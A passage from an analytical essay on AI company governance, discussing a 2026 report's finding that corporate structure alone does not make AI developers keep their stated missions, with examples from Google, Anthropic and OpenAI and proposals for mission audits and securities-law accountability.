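She concludes that corporate structure makes little difference. All three companies say AI matters too much to leave to ordinary commercial incentives, but she thinks they all end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest. A summary of the report, Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, gives the narrower finding that corporate structure alone does not force companies to live up to their missions. She expects stock market listings to add to the pressure.

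The cases here fit the narrower claim. Between late 2024 and early 2026, companies with three different structures each dropped a burdensome promise and gave similar reasons. Google, which has no special structure, is the closest thing to a comparison group, and its retreat from its weapons pledge looks much like Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause.

AI companies sometimes put other concerns ahead of money. Anthropic refused to sell to companies based in China, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee asked for delays to releases. OpenAI's charitable status did not protect its mission by itself, but charity law gave two attorneys general the power to intervene, which helped defeat the attempt to end non-profit control. They would not have had this power over Google.

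Three companies are too few to separate the effects of structure from those of other factors. They compete for the same customers, staff and chips, so pressure on one soon reaches the others. OpenAI's need for money also grew as its structure changed, so comparing its conduct before and after cannot show which of the two mattered. A fairer test would be to examine decisions in which following the mission required a known sacrifice, and check whether companies with stronger structures made that sacrifice more often. Outsiders do not have a full list of those decisions, but mission auditors could compile one.

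Lévesque also looks for ways to hold companies to their word, including the stricter duties that securities law places on listed companies. These duties could make internal audits matter more. If Anthropic told investors that its research had not yet doubled in speed, but an auditor had reported to the board that this was misleading, shareholders who later lost money could use the report as evidence in a lawsuit.
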